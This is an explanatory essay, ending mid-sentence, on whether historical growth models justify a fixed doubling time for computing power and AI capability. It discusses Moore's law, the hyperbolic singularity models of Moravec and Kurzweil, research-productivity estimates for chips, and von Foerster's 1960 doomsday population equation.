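# Do historical growth models support a fixed doubling time for computing power and machine intelligence?

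## What a fixed doubling time claims

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, published it in 1965. People have since applied the term to the speed of computers, the price of computing and, more loosely, the progress of artificial intelligence. Many forecasts of when machines will match human thought assume that a doubling of this kind will continue at the same pace.

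A fixed doubling time is a stronger assumption than continued fast growth. It means that a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, no matter how large it already is or how hard the next improvement has become. People have used the name Moore's law for doubling times of two years, eighteen months and one year. Over thirty years, these multiply a quantity by about 33,000, a million and a billion respectively.

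### Moore's two doubling times

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, made an argument about cost. An integrated circuit puts many components (transistors, resistors and so on) on one piece of silicon. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. At any given time, the cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular number of components per chip. In 1965 that number was 50. It had been rising by "roughly a factor of two per year", and Moore saw no reason why the rate should not stay nearly constant for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He had only a handful of data points, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) notes. In a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, he recalled having no real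 feeling for how precise the extrapolation was. He wanted to persuade readers that chips would make electronics cheap, which didn't require a precise forecast.

The forecast held up better than he had imagined. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then asked what had produced it. Annual doubling from 1959 to 1975 came to an increase of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips explained a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32, or 640 between them. That left a factor of about 100 for what he called "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant giving less of the chip's surface to wiring and isolation and more to working components. There was not much surface left to reclaim. Moore guessed that cleverness could supply another factor of four at most, while the other two trends carried on, and suggested that the count might be doubling every two years by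 the end of the decade. (Chip area and line width alone had been doubling it about every 21 months.)

Moore's first fixed doubling time lasted about a decade after he announced it. He predicted its end by looking at its causes, as the trend itself showed no sign of ending. The two-year version has lasted much longer. Our World in Data's chart of transistor counts shows a doubling about every two years since 1970. Even so, Mollick (2006) found it odd that the industry praised the law as the "only stable ruler", given its actual record.

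The popular figure of eighteen months came from David House, a colleague of Moore's at Intel. Moore told Scientific American, "I never said 18 months." House was talking about the speed of chips, which increased because of faster clocks as well as extra components.

Moore also told the magazine that the law had become, in one respect, a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew that they had to keep up with it to compete, and the industry drew up road maps for doing so. Intel was spending about $2.5 billion on research and development that year, up from about $1.9 billion the year before, and steps that engineers had once taken "relatively casually" now needed teams of people with doctorates. The doubling time can stay steady while the effort behind it rises steeply, and a chart of component counts shows neither that rise nor whether it can continue.

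### Constant, shrinking and vanishing doubling times

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. If D is the doubling time and x₀ the starting value, then after a time t

x = x₀ · 2^(t/D).

With D at two years, growth is about 41% a year, for ever.

Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises, so that doubling times shrink. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study of AI systems that help build their successors, gives a gentle example in which a quantity grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continues indefinitely, the quantity eventually exceeds any exponential but remains finite at every date.

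Double exponential growth is faster than ordinary exponential growth because the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. Like ordinary exponential growth, it never reaches infinity in a finite time. According to Sandberg's (2009) *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil claims this "second level of exponential growth" for computing.

Under hyperbolic growth it does, at least in the formula. Here the growth rate rises as a power of the quantity's own size, and the simplest example is

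x = C/(T − t),

where C is a constant and T is a fixed date. The growth rate works out at 1/(T − t), which equals x/C, so a quantity twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. To find the doubling time, suppose that R years remain before T. The value of x is then C/R. It will have doubled when the denominator has halved, that is, when R/2 years remain. The next doubling always takes half of the time left. With four years to go it takes two years, the one after takes one year, then six months, and infinitely many doublings fit in before T. That date is the finite-time singularity, and the formula must have stopped describing the world before it.

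The table shows how many years each successive doubling takes for quantities whose first doubling takes two years. Linear growth, which adds a fixed amount each year, is at the top for contrast. The double exponential has a growth rate that itself doubles every two years.

| Growth | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Ten doublings take | Limit on total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 2,046 years | none |
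| Exponential | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 years | none |
| Double exponential | 2 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 6.9 years | none |
| Hyperbolic, x = C/(T − t) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | just under 4 years | 4 years |

The bottom row also describes a scenario that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, put forward in 1985 and that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells. In this scenario, AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, so each doubling of computer speed doubles the researchers' speed and halves the wait for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the singularity comes at the end of year four. People who use such models rarely expect computer speed to become infinite. They expect the curve to fit for a while and then fail.

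### Why the chart looks straight

Growth of this kind usually appears on a logarithmic chart, as it did in Moore's article. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. A quantity with a constant doubling time climbs one such step in every interval D, so its graph is a straight line whose slope depends only on D. The line curves upward if the doubling time shrinks and flattens if it lengthens.

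The test works well over a long enough record. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) plots the computing power that $1,000 had bought since 1900, and the curve bends upward. Moravec estimated that the doubling time had fallen from two years after the Second World War to eighteen months in the 1980s and about twelve months by the late 1990s.

The test is weak over a short record, because a short piece of almost any smooth curve is nearly straight. If a quantity's growth rate rises evenly over ten years, so that its doubling time shortens from 24 months to 20, a straight line joining the two ends of that decade on a logarithmic chart stays within about 9% of the true curve. Computers on sale in the same year differ in value for money by far more than that, so ten years of prices would not distinguish the curve from the line. But if both continued for another thirty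 years, the curve's value would be 64 times the line's.

The same problem arises with growth that is about to slow. In the logistic equation, which Sandberg discusses as a model of finite knowledge, a quantity grows exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Its percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the rate is still 90% of its initial value, although just over three doublings remain.

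### Four quantities that can double

"Computing power doubles" can refer to the number of components on a chip, which was Moore's subject. It can also refer to compute per dollar, the operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, or to training compute, the total number of operations used to train one AI model. People often use it as a stand-in for AI capability, meaning what the trained systems can do. The usual forecast is that denser chips make computation cheaper, cheaper computation lets developers use more of it in training, and more training compute makes systems more capable. Each step is a separate empirical claim, and evidence for one mostly doesn't bear on the others.

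Components per chip and compute per dollar grew at different rates even in Moore's 1965 projections. The number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component was to rise from 50 to about 1,000 in five years, a doubling every 14 months, while that cost fell to a tenth, a halving every 18 months. Later the gap had another cause. For decades smaller components also ran faster, but around 2000 heat stopped clock speeds from rising, and designers have since had to find extra speed by running several processors side by side. Measuring how much buyers gained from this requires records of the price and performance of actual computers, because transistor counts don't capture it.

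Training compute is roughly the money spent on a training run multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. When two quantities multiply, their doublings per year add. If compute per dollar doubles every two years and spending on the largest runs doubles every year, training compute doubles one and a half times a year, or once every eight months. If spending then levels off, the doubling time lengthens to two years, even though compute per dollar is still growing at the same rate. Records of individual training runs and their costs can test this link between compute per dollar and training compute.

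The step from compute to capability is the least secure. Better methods or data can improve a system without extra compute, and adding compute can bring little improvement. Testing this step requires scores from systems whose training compute is known.

A doubling time for those scores needs a scale on which doubling means something. In chess, for example, the Elo system rates players so that a given gap in points always corresponds to the same odds of winning, which makes Elo a logarithm of playing strength. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that they have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Current claims that AI capability doubles every so many months mostly rest on one scale, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a system can complete.

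World population and world output, the other series people fit growth models to, don't measure any of these steps. They can only test the more general idea that growth speeds up as the number of people and the resources available for invention increase.

### From hardware curves to machine intelligence

Three writers did most to popularise the inference from growth in computing power to growth in machine intelligence. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, stated it most bluntly in *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), writing that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". He began with the retina, whose work he thought a computer could match with 1 billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second. He then asked when a machine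 of that power would cost about $1,000, and the trend in compute per dollar pointed to the 2020s. To link computing power to capability, he relied on experience in his own field. Robot vision programs had followed white lines when computers ran at a million instructions per second, and roads when they ran at a hundred million.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had already made a similar case in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, "based largely on this trend" in hardware, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil predicted that in about twenty years $1,000 of computation would equal the brain's 20 million billion calculations per second. He conceded that whether the software would exist was more controversial.

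The brain estimates differ widely. *Singularity is Near Appendix*, from Kurzweil's later book, gives about 10^16 calculations per second for reproducing what the brain's regions do and about 10^19 for simulating the finer behaviour of its neurons. The higher figure is 100,000 times Moravec's, if one of his instructions counts as one calculation. Exponential growth reduces the importance of this gap, because a factor of 100,000 is under 17 doublings. But 17 doublings take 17 years at Moravec's late-1990s pace and 34 years at Moore's, so the doubling time matters at least as much as the brain estimate.

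Vinge acknowledged that his forecast could go wrong. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so intelligent machines would come only after hardware was far more powerful than the brain. If single neurons did more computing than most people assumed, the hardware of 1993 might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain's power, and hardware performance might level off before closing the gap because people could not automate the design of ever more complex chips.

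In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange of letters, the economist Robin Hanson questioned the link between hardware and progress by asking whose hardware was supposed to determine how fast the field advanced. If it was the median researcher's computer, the field could speed itself up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it was the largest machine available to any researcher, the argument was different. The distinction still matters because an ordinary researcher's computer improves roughly with compute per dollar, whereas the largest machine also depends on how much somebody is willing to spend.

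Grace (2015) found hardware prices fairly close to Moravec's extrapolation. She also calculated that, on his estimate of the brain, the equivalent hardware became cheaper to run in about 2009 than a person paid $100 an hour. If the estimate and her conversion of it were right, and if hardware mattered much more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution". There had been no such revolution, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong, but the price data were not enough to determine which. This does not refute Moravec, whose forecast was for a $1,000 machine in the 2020s.

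## Equations that make the doubling time constant, shrinking or lengthening

One equation covers most of the growth models that people have applied to computing:

dx/dt = a · x^(1+b).

Here x is the growing quantity, dx/dt is its increase per unit of time, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a · x^b, so b determines how that rate changes as x grows.

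At every stage of a doubling, x is twice as large as it was at the same stage of the previous doubling. Its growth rate is therefore 2^b times as high throughout, and the doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long. The doubling time is constant if b is zero, shrinks if b is positive and lengthens if b is negative. The hyperbola x = C/(T − t) is the case b = 1, and linear growth is the case b = −1.

Small values of b have large effects. If the first doubling takes two years and b = 0, every later doubling also takes two years, and the quantity grows about 33,000-fold in thirty years. With b = 0.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, so the second takes 1.74 years and the sixth takes one year. Infinitely many doublings then occur within 2/(1 − 2^(−0.2)) years, or about 15.5. With b = −0.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so the quantity still grows without limit but falls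 further and further behind an exponential. The sixth doubling takes four years, and the quantity grows only about 350-fold in thirty years.

A value of b too small to detect can produce a singularity. With b = 0.05, each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last. Nobody could detect that change in a few doublings of noisy price data, yet the formula reaches infinity after 59 years.

Sandberg uses the same equation in his survey, writing φ for the exponent 1 + b, and reports an argument by the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen that only the exponential case is plausible. They required knowledge to be finite at every future date and above zero at every past date. A positive b violates the first condition because x becomes infinite at a finite date. If b is negative, the doublings get shorter going back in time, so x reaches zero at some past date, about 13.5 years before the start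 in the example above. Only b = 0, which gives exponential growth, meets both conditions. Sandberg was unpersuaded, and rightly, since a model of a technology doesn't have to hold forever.

### Moravec's model of computers that do research

The general equation gives no reason for b to have any particular value. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, offered one by asking who produces the knowledge that makes computers faster. He called the world's stock of knowledge W and computer speed V, and assumed that equal additions to W multiply V by equal factors. With units chosen to remove the constants,

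V = exp(W).

He had independent innovations in mind. If one discovery halves the steps in a calculation, a second gets twice the computation out of the same number of logic gates, and a third fits twice as many gates into the same space, the three together make an eightfold improvement.

He began with "the old days", when a roughly constant number of people worked without help from computers and added to knowledge at a steady rate. That makes dW/dt = 1, so W = t and V = exp(t), which is Moore's law with its fixed doubling time.

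Then he supposed that computers produce all new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, so that dW/dt = V. Because V = exp(W), the percentage growth rate of V equals dW/dt, which here is V. So dV/dt = V², the general equation with b = 1. The solution is the hyperbola V = −1/t, where t is negative and rises towards a singularity at zero.

Moravec thought it most realistic that people would keep working at their steady pace while computers gradually overtook them. That makes dW/dt = 1 + V, and

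V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1).

In these units, computers contribute as much as people when V = 1, which happens exactly one old-style doubling time before the singularity. If people working alone had doubled computer speed every two years, that point would come two years before the singularity. Seven years before the singularity, computers would contribute about a tenth as much as people, and progress would be 10% faster than the old trend. Thirteen years before, it would be 1% faster. A forecaster living then could fit a straight line closely to decades of data and still be badly wrong about the next fifteen years.

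Moravec called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of multiplying its effect, and searching through a larger stock of it may take more computation. So he tried slower relationships. The equations still produced a singularity when he replaced W in the exponent with its square root or fourth root. Setting V equal to W gave ordinary exponential growth, with no singularity, but V = W² produced one again. He arrived at the square by supposing that each computer's power and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. If people still contribute, the solution is then W = tan(t), which is infinite at t = π/2.

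He later reduced all this to one line. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, starts from x = 1 and solves

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), which gives x = (n/(n − t))^n.

This is the general equation with b = 1/n, and the singularity comes at t = n. A larger n brings the exponent closer to 1 and makes the singularity later, but it disappears only in the limit as n goes to infinity, where the formula becomes the exponential e^t.

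A double exponential still lies between the exponential and every one of these powers. Moravec found one by making the percentage growth rate 1 + log x, which gives x = exp(e^t − 1). Squaring that rate, to (1 + log x)², brings back the singularity, at t = 1. No plausible set of measurements could distinguish a logarithm from a squared logarithm, so anyone choosing between these equations needs a reason other than how well they fit the data.

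### Kurzweil's objection and Felten's

Kurzweil gave such a reason in an exchange with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes. He said it was hard to justify theoretically an equation in which knowledge grows as its own size raised to a power greater than 1. He proposed a logarithm instead, by analogy with networks. He argued that the internet's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, not in proportion to it. With n users, the total value is then n · log n, compared with n² under the better-known Metcalfe's law. A growth rate of this form leads to Moravec's double exponential. Kurzweil thought that data might support this much acceleration, but he tentatively ruled out anything faster because he found infinite information so unlikely.

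He was right that Moravec assumed his exponents rather than measuring them. But the logarithm is also a guess, and a network's value to its users may have little to do with how fast it helps them improve computers.

Kurzweil's own growth model has a different weakness. It assumes that the resources available for computation grow exponentially, regardless of how much is known, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to existing knowledge multiplied by those resources. The doubling time of knowledge therefore halves each time the resources double, on a fixed schedule. Sandberg asked why greater knowledge would not also increase the resources, for instance by making the economy richer. If it did, even slightly, b would be positive and the model would produce the singularity that Kurzweil had ruled out.

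Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, was more sceptical. In the center's post *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity and that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows super-exponentially.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed Felten's second claim in a comment below the post. He wrote that output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that over longer periods almost every measure of human output has accelerated, and annual population growth rose from 0.001% to 1%. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever. He thought the useful question was whether they could still reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would call a singularity whether or not the formula held afterwards. Felten's first claim is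 also too strong, since Moravec had given a theoretical basis. Moravec's assumptions may be false, but disproving a literal infinity doesn't show that they are.

Felten makes a better argument in his second post for CITP, because he challenges the feedback itself. He starts from computer chess, where a linear rise in ratings required exponential improvements in both hardware and algorithms. If designing computers is like chess, each doubling of a machine's intelligence, x, adds only a fixed amount to its performance as a designer. Then dx/dt is proportional to log x, and x grows roughly as t · log t, barely faster than a straight line. Each doubling takes almost twice as long as the last. Felten found this "very plausible", though he accepted that nobody can know for sure.

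Felten assumes, without discussing it, that improvements add, whereas in Moravec's model they multiply. With Felten's logarithm in that model, knowledge grows at the rate dW/dt = log V. Since log V equals W, W grows exponentially and V grows double exponentially. The same diminishing returns to intelligence therefore produce near-linear progress if improvements add and ever shorter doubling times if they multiply. Chess ratings don't help settle which is right, because they measure how well a program plays, not how much it could speed up the making of its successor.

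### Putting research effort into the equation

Economists approach the problem by making research effort a separate quantity. If A is the level of a technology and R is the effort that goes into improving it, then, leaving out a constant,

growth rate of A = A^(−β) · R^λ.

The exponent β measures how much harder each further percentage improvement becomes as the technology advances. If researchers duplicate one another's work, doubling their number less than doubles progress, and the exponent λ is below 1.

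If effort stays constant, this is the general equation with b = −β, and any positive β makes doublings lengthen. For the doubling time to stay constant, R^λ must grow in proportion to A^β. Each doubling of A then requires effort to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ), so effort must grow exponentially.

The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When effort grows exponentially, its cumulative total soon doubles at the same pace as the effort itself, so if r is 5 and A doubles every two years, effort has to double every ten. A forecast with a fixed doubling time therefore depends on research effort continuing to grow exponentially, through more researchers or better-equipped ones.

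The technology may itself supply the research effort. If R is proportional to A, the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β), so b = λ − β. Growth accelerates when λ is larger than β (r above 1) and is exponential when they are equal (r = 1). When r is below 1, the doublings get longer even though effort keeps rising, because the problems become harder faster than the research force grows. The economist Michael Kremer's population model has a similar loop, in which more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people. Forecasts that AI will speed up AI research depend on estimates of r for that research.

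Investment can also create a feedback loop. Sandberg describes a model in which people invest a fixed share of output in capital, and capital helps to produce both goods and new technology. Even with a constant population, the model can reach a singularity if the exponents on capital and existing technology in the research equation sum to more than 1, though neither has to exceed 1 on its own.

In Sandberg's formal version of Solomonoff's scenario, AI researchers run on the computers they improve. Money buys artificial researchers, who join a constant number of human ones, and the growth rate of compute per dollar is proportional to the total number of researchers. If compute per dollar initially doubles every four years and the first year's spending would buy as many artificial researchers as there are human ones, the singularity comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that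 spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half, so a hundredfold cut in spending makes the wait less than five times as long. But the model omits the research equation's β, so the last doubling is no harder than the first. The results depend mostly on that assumption, which the history of chips can test.

### How much research each doubling of chip density took

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested it by comparing the steady growth in transistors per chip with the research effort behind it. To measure effort, they added up the research and development spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world, then divided each year's total by the average earnings of American men with a university degree. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. The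 measure includes spending on laboratory equipment and gives less weight to researchers who earn less, on the theory that firms pay more talented researchers more. For transistors per chip, they assumed constant growth of 35% a year, which with continuous compounding is a doubling every two years.

Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose by a factor of 18. If each researcher had remained as productive as in 1971, the growth rate would also have risen by a factor of 18, and the doubling time would have shrunk from two years to about six weeks, but it stayed at about two years. The version published in the American Economic Review, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), also reports that research effort rose by a factor of more than 18.

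Research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, doubling about every ten years, while the number of transistors doubled every two, so r was about 5. With λ set at 1, Bloom and colleagues put β at 0.2. The earlier example with b = −0.2 therefore describes what would happen to Moore's law if research effort stopped growing. The improvement over thirty years would be 350-fold instead of 33,000-fold.

The value of r depends on whose research is counted. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% by 2010, so much of its later research spending may have been unrelated to fitting more transistors on a chip. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured research effort in several ways. The table's last column is the doubling time of research effort divided by the two-year doubling time of transistor counts.

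| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Effort doubled every | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 10.3 years | about 5 |
| Each firm's spending, scaled by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 14.5 years | about 7 |
| Broad count, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of other chips | 26-fold | 9.1 years | about 4.5 |
| Intel only, scaled by patents | 347-fold | 5.1 years | about 2.5 |

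The Intel row is the least informative. In 1971 the company accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research, so its 347-fold rise partly reflects its growth from a small firm into a large one. In the other rows, r is between about 4.5 and 7. Allowing for duplicated work doesn't change r much. When Bloom and colleagues set λ at 0.75 instead of 1, research productivity fell more slowly, so β was also smaller and the ratio of λ to β stayed near 5.

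Chips were an unusually rewarding subject for research. By comparison, Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, which corresponds to an r of about 0.3. Research productivity still halved every ten years in semiconductors, faster than in the whole economy, because firms increased their research effort so quickly that they soon used up the easier improvements.

An r of 5 is well above 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but that threshold applies only if the technology supplies its own research effort. For chips, each doubling of transistors would have to double the effective number of chip researchers. From 1971 to 2014, rising budgets supplied the extra effort, so data from that period show how much chips improved as research effort grew, but not whether computers could take over the research.

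### What critics say of the measure

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues first object to Bloom and colleagues' definition of an idea as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold in the same data. Both definitions fit the same exponential curve. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on Bloom and colleagues' working paper, likewise questions using the percentage definition as the benchmark.

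Bloom and colleagues had conceded part of this objection in their paper, writing that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The objection weakens the general claim about ideas much more than it weakens the use of these figures in forecasting, because someone who assumes a fixed doubling time needs to know how much research effort it takes to keep exponential growth going.

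Guzey and colleagues also argue that the 18-fold figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Leaving out research on other products reduces it to 8, as Bloom and colleagues had found. If half the remaining semiconductor research went into things like solar cells and sensors, it would fall to 4. If the typical chip researcher fell from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability because the best people left for software, the remaining increase would disappear. And if ageing, bureaucratic firms made research half as effective, ideas for denser chips would have become easier to find.

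These are suppositions, and Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant. The adjustment for talent also overlaps with the division by wages, which already gives less weight to weaker researchers if pay follows ability. The adjustment for other uses of semiconductors is more persuasive. With a fourfold rise in effort, r would be about 11, and research effort would still have to grow to maintain a fixed doubling time, but more slowly than the headline figure suggests.

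Finally, they argue that a study of a single technology can miss progress that comes from replacing it. A researcher a century or two earlier would have had to study gears, relays or vacuum tubes, and would have learned nothing about transistors. Returns can diminish within every technology while new ones keep replacing the old. A price series that covers several kinds of computing machine can test this possibility, whereas transistor counts cannot because they begin with the transistor.

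### How the industry made the doubling time a target

Chip makers' belief in a steady doubling, which they then worked to keep up with, came partly from a misleading graph.

Mollick traces it to two articles that Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, published in 1977 in Science and Scientific American. Noyce reprinted Moore's graph from 1975. Moore had plotted only chips close to the limit of what manufacturers could make, and he had no points for 1965 to 1968 because no product of those years came close. Noyce's caption left out the restriction to complex chips, so readers saw what looked like uninterrupted growth over almost twenty years. A graph with the missing chips would have been much less regular.

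Moore had said only that the new doubling time would be nearer two years than one, and people then used "Moore's law" for whatever rate the industry achieved. Mollick measured 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density had doubled about every 26 months. By then companies were basing their production schedules on Moore's law.

In the 1990s the industry wrote the schedule down in the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a project led by the American trade association for chip makers. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan dates the roadmap to 1992. According to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government worked on "a set of industry requirements". They projected chip technology fifteen years ahead and drew up a complete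 roadmap for each major technology that manufacturing would need. The 1994 edition extended the trends of the time to 2010 and was meant to serve as "an industry standard Moore's Law", according to the trade publication Semiconductor Digest.

A shared schedule is useful because a chip maker that wants finer lines also needs new optical equipment, materials and testing methods, mostly from other firms. If those firms know what the industry will need and when, they can start their research years ahead. The schedule probably also discouraged anyone from moving much faster, since a maker that was ready two years early would have had to wait for its suppliers.

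In the research equation, this means choosing the growth rate of A and then paying for whatever R it requires. Moore's law has therefore been regular partly because firms kept to a plan, which is why IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* calls it "an ongoing act of creation by engineers". Firms can keep to such a plan only while they are willing to pay for it. At the baseline r of about 5, another thirty years of two-year doublings would require research effort to rise about eightfold. The roadmap became international in 1998, when Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined, and continued in that form until 2016.

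## Hyperbolic fits to world population and output

Estimates of world population and output cover thousands of years, compared with about sixty for transistor counts, which is long enough for growth to have changed pace several times. Growth accelerated over most of the past ten thousand years, and doubling times shrank from millennia to decades. Several people have fitted hyperbolas to these estimates, and the curves reach infinity in the first half of this century. But growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s and 1970s, and researchers still disagree about what that means.

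### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published an equation for world population in the journal Science. They had collected 24 estimates running from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best-fitting curve was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The estimates typically lay about 7% away from it. Because the exponent is so close to 1, this is almost exactly the hyperbola x = C/(T − t), and each doubling takes about half of the time remaining until late 2026.

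Von Foerster and his colleagues expected a curve of this kind because people cooperate. In the logistic equation, which biologists use for fruit flies and bacteria, growth slows as numbers rise because individuals compete for the same food. They argued that a species able to communicate can join forces against its environment, and that a larger population may do so more effectively. They therefore let the growth rate rise as a power of the population, N. Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that exponential growth needs no contact between people. If two villages each grow by 1% a year, their combined population also grows by 1%, whether or not the villagers ever meet. When the growth rate depends on the total population, people must be affecting one another somehow, for instance by copying inventions.

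The .87 in the formula corresponds to mid-November. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) says von Foerster chose Friday the 13th as a joke, because it was his birthday. He did not expect the population to become infinite. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he wanted a "peoplo-stat", a means of holding population steady, such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

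The stated margin of error was five and a half years either way. The three engineers also calculated that Charlemagne, with the population evidence available to him, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These figures assume the rulers knew which equation to use. Even in 1960 the data did not determine the date as closely as the margin suggests. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the formula, a singularity around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17. A later date combined with a larger exponent produces nearly the same curve over the past, so the two are hard to estimate separately.

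### Ahead of the curve, then behind it

The article started a "rich and, at times, petty debate", according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. The demographer Ansley Coale was among those who wrote to Science in 1961. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), one objection was that the equation ignored practical limits on how quickly people can multiply. That objection was correct, because the formula has population growing by 14% a year in 2020, which is faster than any human population could grow through births.

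For a long time, however, the formula matched the data better than its critics' expectations did. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the exchange that followed, including the engineers' 1962 reply, James Serrin's 1975 note in Science, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and Umpleby's 1987 "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The table below compares the formula with actual population. The actual figures up to 1990 are those Kremer (1993) used in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and the later ones are rounded United Nations estimates. Growth rates are annual averages from each date to the next.

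| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Formula's growth to next date | Actual growth to next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 6.8% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | | |

World population was above the hyperbolic curve until the early 1990s. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, found it still above the curve in 1994, half-way to the predicted date, while IBTimes UK says it began to fall below around 1993. The curve given by the published formula crosses actual population at about that time.

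The growth rates had diverged earlier. Actual growth was faster than the formula's in the 1960s, about the same in the 1970s and clearly slower in the 1980s. Umpleby wrote in 1987 that population was ahead of schedule. He was right about its size, but the acceleration that the equation describes had already stopped. The lead that population had built up by 1970 took more than twenty years to disappear. Anyone who checks a growth forecast only by its level can miss a slowdown in the same way.

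Falling birth rates account for much of the break. Von Foerster and his colleagues estimated that keeping the population steady would require about half as many births per head as in 1960. According to IBTimes UK, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then, but population is still rising because death rates have fallen too.

The equation is back in the news as 13 November 2026 approaches, but it has already failed. World population is a little over 8 billion, the figure the formula gives for about the start of 2004.

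### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster appealed to cooperation but did not explain how it would make a larger population grow faster. Kremer offered an explanation based on the economics of invention. An invention costs the same to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and one person's use leaves no less for others. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone benefits from all of them.

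Kremer combined this with Malthus's view that technology limits population. Land is fixed, so adding people lowers output per head. Whenever better technology raises income above subsistence, population grows until income falls back. If land's share of output is one third, which Kremer considered a generous estimate, a technology twice as productive eventually supports eight times as many people.

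The loop then closes in two steps. The growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and the growth rate of population is proportional to that of technology. So

growth rate of population = g · N/(1 − α),

where g is each person's research productivity and 1 − α is land's share of output. In terms of the general growth equation, b = 1, the same hyperbola that von Foerster had fitted.

The result doesn't depend much on whether inventions add to technology or multiply it, which is where Felten's and Moravec's models differed. Kremer worked out the less favourable case, in which every invention adds a fixed amount. The population growth rate is then proportional to about N^(2/3), which still produces a singularity. Each invention adds a smaller percentage to existing technology than the last, but the number of inventors rises fast enough to more than compensate.

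He tested the prediction on estimates from one million BC to 1990, divided into 37 periods. On average, each additional billion people went with population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and the line relating the two passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. The average growth rates he gives correspond to these doubling times:

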